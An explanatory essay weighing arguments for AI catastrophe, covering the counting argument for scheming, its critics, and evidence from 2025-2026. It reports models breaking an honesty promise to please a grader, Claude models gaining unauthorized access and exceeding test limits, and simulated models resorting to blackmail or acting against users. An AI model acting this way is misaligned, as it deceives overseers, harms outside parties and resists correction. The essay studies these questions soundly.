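Critics most often cite the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It continued a piece of text by predicting one word, or part of a word, after another. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Newspapers reported that the program was "too dangerous" to release. OpenAI then released progressively larger versions, and published the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

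This looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself but an early warning about language models in general, since people later used better ones to write spam and propaganda in bulk. It was not a warning about extinction. The agent argument would have given no reason for alarm about GPT-2, which had no plans and could barely keep a story consistent for a page.

The argument didn't predict that past technologies would end the world, and they didn't, but this is little evidence for it, because it wouldn't have predicted that a pocket calculator would end the world either. For the same reason, when companies release one model after another and the world doesn't end, this is little evidence against the argument, though it does show that people who expected those particular models to end the world were wrong.

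### The counting argument for scheming

Some reasoning about future AI also applies to networks that already exist, so researchers can test it now. One example is the counting argument for scheming, which Carlsmith discussed in a 2023 report. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can escape correction and gain power later. According to the argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well now. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

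Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network that generalizes, meaning that it handles new examples correctly, must compute a fairly specific function, while a network that has only memorized its training examples can do anything with new ones. There are therefore more possible memorizers, so by the same reasoning training should produce a memorizer. But networks usually generalize well, so this reasoning leads to a false conclusion.

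They illustrate this with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. The researchers trained it on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Each sum can take 19,999 values, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. A set of answers picked at random would get about one problem in 20,000 right, but the network still learned to add.

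Other researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and produced ones that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training passed near many such solutions but ended at a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right. So training doesn't choose at random among all the solutions that fit the training data.

Garfinkel had made a similar point about engineering in his 2020 interview. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, each either open or closed, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements has them all closed, and manufacturers choose that one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this kind of counting argument to the creationist argument that a working protein could never have evolved because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Neither aeroplane design nor natural selection draws from the possibilities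 at random.

The count also depends on how we describe the possibilities. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is one third. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is one half. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is one quarter. People who count possible AI goals also have to choose a method, and they rarely have a reason for their choice.

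Several replies defend a better version of the argument. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that we should count the settings of a network's internal numbers instead of the functions it could compute. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. Another participant asked what the counting adds once simplicity decides the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 percent.

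Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued that training removes a network's arithmetic errors because they lower its score. But a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal, so you can't tell from its score which goal it has. He accepted that this applies only to systems able to plan such a deception, and that the counting argument adds almost nothing if we have other reasons to rule those systems out.

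Another objection is that the comparison relies on hindsight. Researchers once had good reason to expect networks to memorize, and they spent years developing techniques to prevent it. Their success doesn't show that the worry was foolish. But they could tell when a network had memorized, because it failed on new examples, and they could then try again. A good schemer would pass the tests, so developers might not know there was anything to fix.

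The plain counting argument is therefore a bad one, and the better versions depend on facts about how training shapes goals. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and an estimate that low requires evidence against scheming. They gave some reasons, including that networks are badly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning, but that reason is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

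### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 30, 2025), El Louadi argued that the evidence so far should make us more sceptical of catastrophe in the near future. Sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines, El Louadi wrote, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misalignment that resisted correction.

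How much more sceptical we should become depends on how strongly the theory predicted these things by that date. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident in the theory, and it implied a 90 percent chance that they would appear by 2025. Not seeing them lowers our confidence to 9 percent. If the theory implied only a 10 percent chance, our confidence falls to 47 percent. For most of the sixty years since Good wrote, computers could not hold a conversation, and no version of the theory predicted that such computers would take over.

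El Louadi's claim about self-improvement was about a sustained process that needs no human help, and nobody has reported one. The weaker claim, that people control every stage of progress, has held up less well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the independent evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

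El Louadi also took sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a sign that models defer to people instead of pursuing power. But a model that cares only about getting high marks might also flatter people. To distinguish it from a model that wants to do what its developers intend, researchers need a case where doing what the developers intend would earn a lower mark.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases. They took copies of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They then trained each copy further on invented documents about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and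 an identical copy learned the reverse. They used documents because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may suspect a test.

In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. A copy from late in training broke it 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On coding tasks, later copies also followed the grader's preferences more than earlier copies did, while their responses to other people's preferences changed little.

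This is good evidence that training can produce a system that follows something other than its developers' intentions, but it is poor evidence for the counting argument. The models followed what training rewarded, as someone who studied the process might have guessed, rather than a random goal from a vast space. The copies also had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used.

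Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second would be much closer to scheming. But they support Byrnes's point about good marks. A model that seeks reward and one that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests may not reveal the difference.

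Incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 provided evidence from outside the laboratory. In September Anthropic assessed four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found that the models tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between models or attempts to evade oversight.

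A similar problem arose in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude went beyond what the exercise allowed in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions or took other actions it should not have taken on real websites. Anthropic judged the harm minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

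Models have shown something more like goals of their own in simulations. In work by Anthropic's alignment researchers, models sometimes acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or influence a colleague. In earlier simulations, some had resorted to blackmail. One explanation, from the agent argument, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a different explanation from the company, which traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival.

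If the models resorted to blackmail because they were imitating stories, better training material should stop it, but if they were protecting their goals, it should return as models become more capable, whatever they have read. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail, which favours the imitation explanation. This evidence is weakened by the fact that models sometimes recognize tests, as examples from Højmark and colleagues show.

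The table sets this evidence against the premises of the agent argument.

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems pursue goals | Strong for assigned tasks: in Anthropic's four incidents, models kept working for 10 hours or more and got around obstacles | Whether they will have lasting goals outside any task |
| Training can produce aims that developers did not intend | Supported by Højmark and colleagues, in models without safety training | How often such aims survive safety training |
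| Those aims would be disastrous for people if fully pursued | Little: the harm came from recklessness on a task | Almost everything |
| Developers won't be able to correct the problem in time | Mixed: in a re-creation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent | Whether corrections will keep working as models get better at recognizing tests |
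| AI systems could take control from humanity | None of these incidents came close | Everything |

Mild AI failures have come before any extreme one, as Garfinkel predicted. But people who regard AI as ordinary engineering also expected failures, just as boilers burst before engineers made them safe. If the agent argument made such failures 90 percent likely by 2026 and the ordinary engineering view made them 60 percent likely, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 4 percent risk to about 6 percent.

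Other observations would separate the two views better, and both sides could commit to them now. If the agent argument is right, we should find models that keep the same unintended aim from one task to the next, hide it when they think someone is checking, and hide it more skilfully after developers try to remove it. If AI is ordinary engineering, faults should remain tied to particular tasks and become rarer as developers fix them. Researchers can look for these signs in systems too weak to do lasting damage. They can't safely test whether a much stronger system could take control from everyone, because a full trial would itself be the catastrophe.
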